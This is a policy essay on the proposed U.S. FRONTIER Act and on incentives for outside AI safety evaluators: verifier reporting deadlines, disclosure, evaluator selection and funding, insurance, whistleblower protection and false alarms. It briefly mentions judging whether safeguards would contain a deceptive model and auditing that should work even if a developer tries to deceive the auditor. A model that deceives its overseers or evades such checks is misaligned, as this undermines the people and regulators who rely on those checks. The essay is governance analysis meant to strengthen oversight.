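The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create two kinds of outside review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally.

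The licensed verifier would report at least every six months, and whenever an earlier reassuring finding no longer held. Suppose the verifier decides on June 1 that the safeguards it approved in April are no longer enough for a more capable model. The Commerce Department and the developer would get its report by June 8. The developer would have until June 15 to explain what it will do, and the verifier until June 22 to judge whether that is enough. The department would receive the developer's explanation and the verifier's judgment by June 29. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce by June 4.

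This is much faster than the two to three months METR took over its latest reviews of Anthropic's risk report. But each deadline runs from the verifier's own "determination", so the verifier would still control when it starts, as an auditor does under section 10A. The bill is stricter with developers, who must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened, whether or not they have reached a conclusion. Applying that test to verifiers would make it harder for them to delay a warning by continuing to investigate.

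The public might not see the most urgent warnings. The bill requires developers to publish a redacted version of each regular report within 30 days, but not of the seven-day reports. It also exempts both kinds of report from freedom-of-information requests.

The Commerce Department would have less power to act on a private finding than a bank regulator has. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. For less urgent problems, the bill would fine a developer that didn't respond to the verifier, but it doesn't expressly provide a fine for one that responded by rejecting the recommended repairs. The department might be able to close this gap by regulation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill,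 wants the government to have more power to act early. A more critical essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the office in charge will be unprepared and short of resources.

The standard for adequate safeguards is also loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier that wants to keep its client could find a serious flaw in a very useful model and still call it acceptable without lying.

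The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless lawmakers pass it first. On November 19, Trahan released a summary, but not the text, of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is interest in both parties, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

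### Assurance levels and oversight of evaluators

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could tell from a published level how hard an evaluator had looked, and so how much reassurance to take from its silence. Continuous checks could also catch problems that arise between annual reviews. The proposal addresses the main failing of Enron's rating agencies, which hadn't looked hard enough, but it wouldn't make an evaluator that already has a serious concern disclose it sooner.

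Oversight of the evaluators might help with that. A regulator could inspect their working papers and ask when they first noticed a problem. The record in finance is mixed. After the United States created a national audit regulator in 2003, opinion shopping fell sharply and then rebounded, and German regulators took almost three years to discipline EY over Wirecard. Inspection can deter evaluators from withholding concerns in the future, but it is too slow to do much about a concern they are withholding now.

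### Who pays, and who chooses

Pooled funding would have developers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. It addresses delay caused by fear of losing a fee. The Gujarat experiment supports pooled funding, but only as part of a package in which plants also couldn't choose their auditors. Laboratory evidence also suggests that removing this choice matters, since auditors became lenient from being chosen, not from being paid. A pool would change almost nothing for METR, because donors fund it.

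Having a public body assign evaluators would therefore probably do more. None of the AI rules in the table does this. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would let the Commerce Department order a fresh assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, though the findings would often be opinions instead of measurements.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of evaluators to choose from. If only four were qualified and two of them had business ties to a developer, only the other two could be assigned to it, and the developer would soon know both well. A simpler measure is to let the developer choose its evaluator but fix the term at several years, as in Belgium. Governments could also require a public notice whenever a developer drops an evaluator, as American law already does for auditors. That would cost little, and it would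 expose developers' shopping for lenient evaluators, which outsiders currently can't measure.

### Insurers with money at risk

An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays when a model causes damage, so it has a financial reason to find problems early. It can also raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy without proof that the model is unsafe. Insurance is therefore an attractive remedy when assessors bear too little of the harm from failures they miss.

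However, insurers cap what they pay. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%. The expected loss is $2 billion a year for society but only $20 million for the insurer. A yearly premium of $30 million would make the policy profitable, and the insurer would have little reason to object to the risk.

Finance also provides a discouraging precedent. Before the mortgage crisis, specialist insurers such as MBIA and Ambac put their own capital behind mortgage securities. That gave them a reason to be careful, but they still misjudged the securities so badly that Ambac went bankrupt in 2010.

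An insurer that becomes worried may tell only its client, since a public warning could invite lawsuits that the insurer would have to pay for. Requiring insurers to publish their premiums and refusals of coverage would partly solve this, because a sharp rise in premiums would be an early warning. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses such as data breaches, which insurers can learn from, than to rare disasters.

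### Protecting the people who warn

An evaluator that gives a warning may be sued, but the FRONTIER Act would mainly protect evaluators that fail to give one. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. This immunity probably wouldn't apply if a developer sued a verifier over sales lost to a false alarm, because no catastrophe would have occurred. Section 10A protects auditors from liability for what they report, and similar protection for evaluators would encourage early warnings.

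Employees need protection too. An earlier draft of the U.S. House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the introduced version doesn't. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, but outside evaluators aren't the developer's employees. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, staff elsewhere may also want to know in advance which conversations the law protects, not just that they could sue afterwards.

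Protection against lawsuits would not restore lost access. The bill would require developers to give licensed verifiers access to the unredacted records, systems and staff they reasonably need. A verifier would also have to describe in its report any important limit on what it could see. But the developer could still hire a more lenient verifier when the contract ended.

### Fixed dates and simultaneous reports

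A fixed publication date stops a developer from delaying a report through a slow review and an evaluator from waiting for a better moment. It also makes a missing report informative, as it is with auditors. But an evaluator may hesitate to speak before the date, as with Europe's calendar for government credit ratings. A calendar therefore needs an exception for urgent concerns, such as the FRONTIER Act's seven-day reports.

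Sending a report to the government and the developer on the same day removes the private negotiation that usually comes first. Moody's withheld its downgrade of Enron after such a negotiation. Skipping this step also leaves more mistakes in the first version. METR's early draft on Anthropic, for example, contained several objections that Anthropic resolved before publication. The bill lets the developer respond after the government has the report, so mistakes can still be corrected without delaying the warning.

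If several evaluators published on the same day, none could wait to see what the others wrote. But they could still all stay silent, like the assessors in the earlier worked example, none of whom wanted to warn alone.

A regulator could break this deadlock by accepting sealed warnings and publishing them only after two evaluators had warned about the same developer. With the example's numbers and a 30% chance of failure, an evaluator who submitted a warning would expect to lose 8.6 if another evaluator had also submitted one and 12 if nobody else had, so submitting one would be no worse than staying silent. This would help only where several evaluators examine the same question, so it would not have helped with METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

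### What could go wrong

A stronger duty to warn may reduce missed failures but produce more false alarms, as Belgium's 2000 audit standard did. The FRONTIER Act would also encourage verifiers to warn more often. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. The bill has no matching penalty for a false alarm.

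The developer's power to choose its verifier discourages warnings, because a false alarm can lose the verifier business. If a verifier would lose 20 units by losing its licence for failing to warn, and 5 units of business from a false alarm, it should warn when the chance of failure exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. If a regulator assigned the verifier and the loss from a false alarm fell to 1 unit, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Combining every remedy could therefore send the government too many weak warnings. Grading warnings by urgency, as rating agencies do with outlooks and watches, would make them easier to manage than raising the threshold again would.

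Industry groups worry more about leaks. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The introduced bill lets developers impose security rules on verifiers and redact public reports, but it also makes the government another place from which secrets could be stolen. That risk is a reason to give the department the conclusions and key evidence promptly while leaving the most sensitive files with the developer, where officials can inspect them.

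The supply of evaluators is a harder problem. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, another trade group, objects that audits would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His answer is fairly persuasive for Illinois, because checking whether a company followed its own written procedures is ordinary audit work. But judging whether safeguards would contain a deceptive model is not ordinary audit work, and large accounting firms often have other business with developers.

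The FRONTIER Act would address the shortage by starting the requirement a year after the department licenses a verifier that can take on a client. It would also let competing verifiers choose their methods, which King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees as an advantage. That flexibility avoids writing today's immature tests into law, but it also means TechNet's objection would apply more strongly to the federal bill than to the Illinois law.

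Finally, developers may share less when anything they share could trigger a report to the government. OpenAI let METR and Redwood return twice for more data about the Hugging Face incident, though no law required it to give them any access. A developer facing a legal duty might hand over only what is requested, or keep fewer written records of its doubts. Compulsory access is still worth having, because voluntary access depends on the developer's goodwill, which evaluators are afraid to lose. But a verifier has to know what to ask for, and the best leads may come from a developer's staff talking freely.
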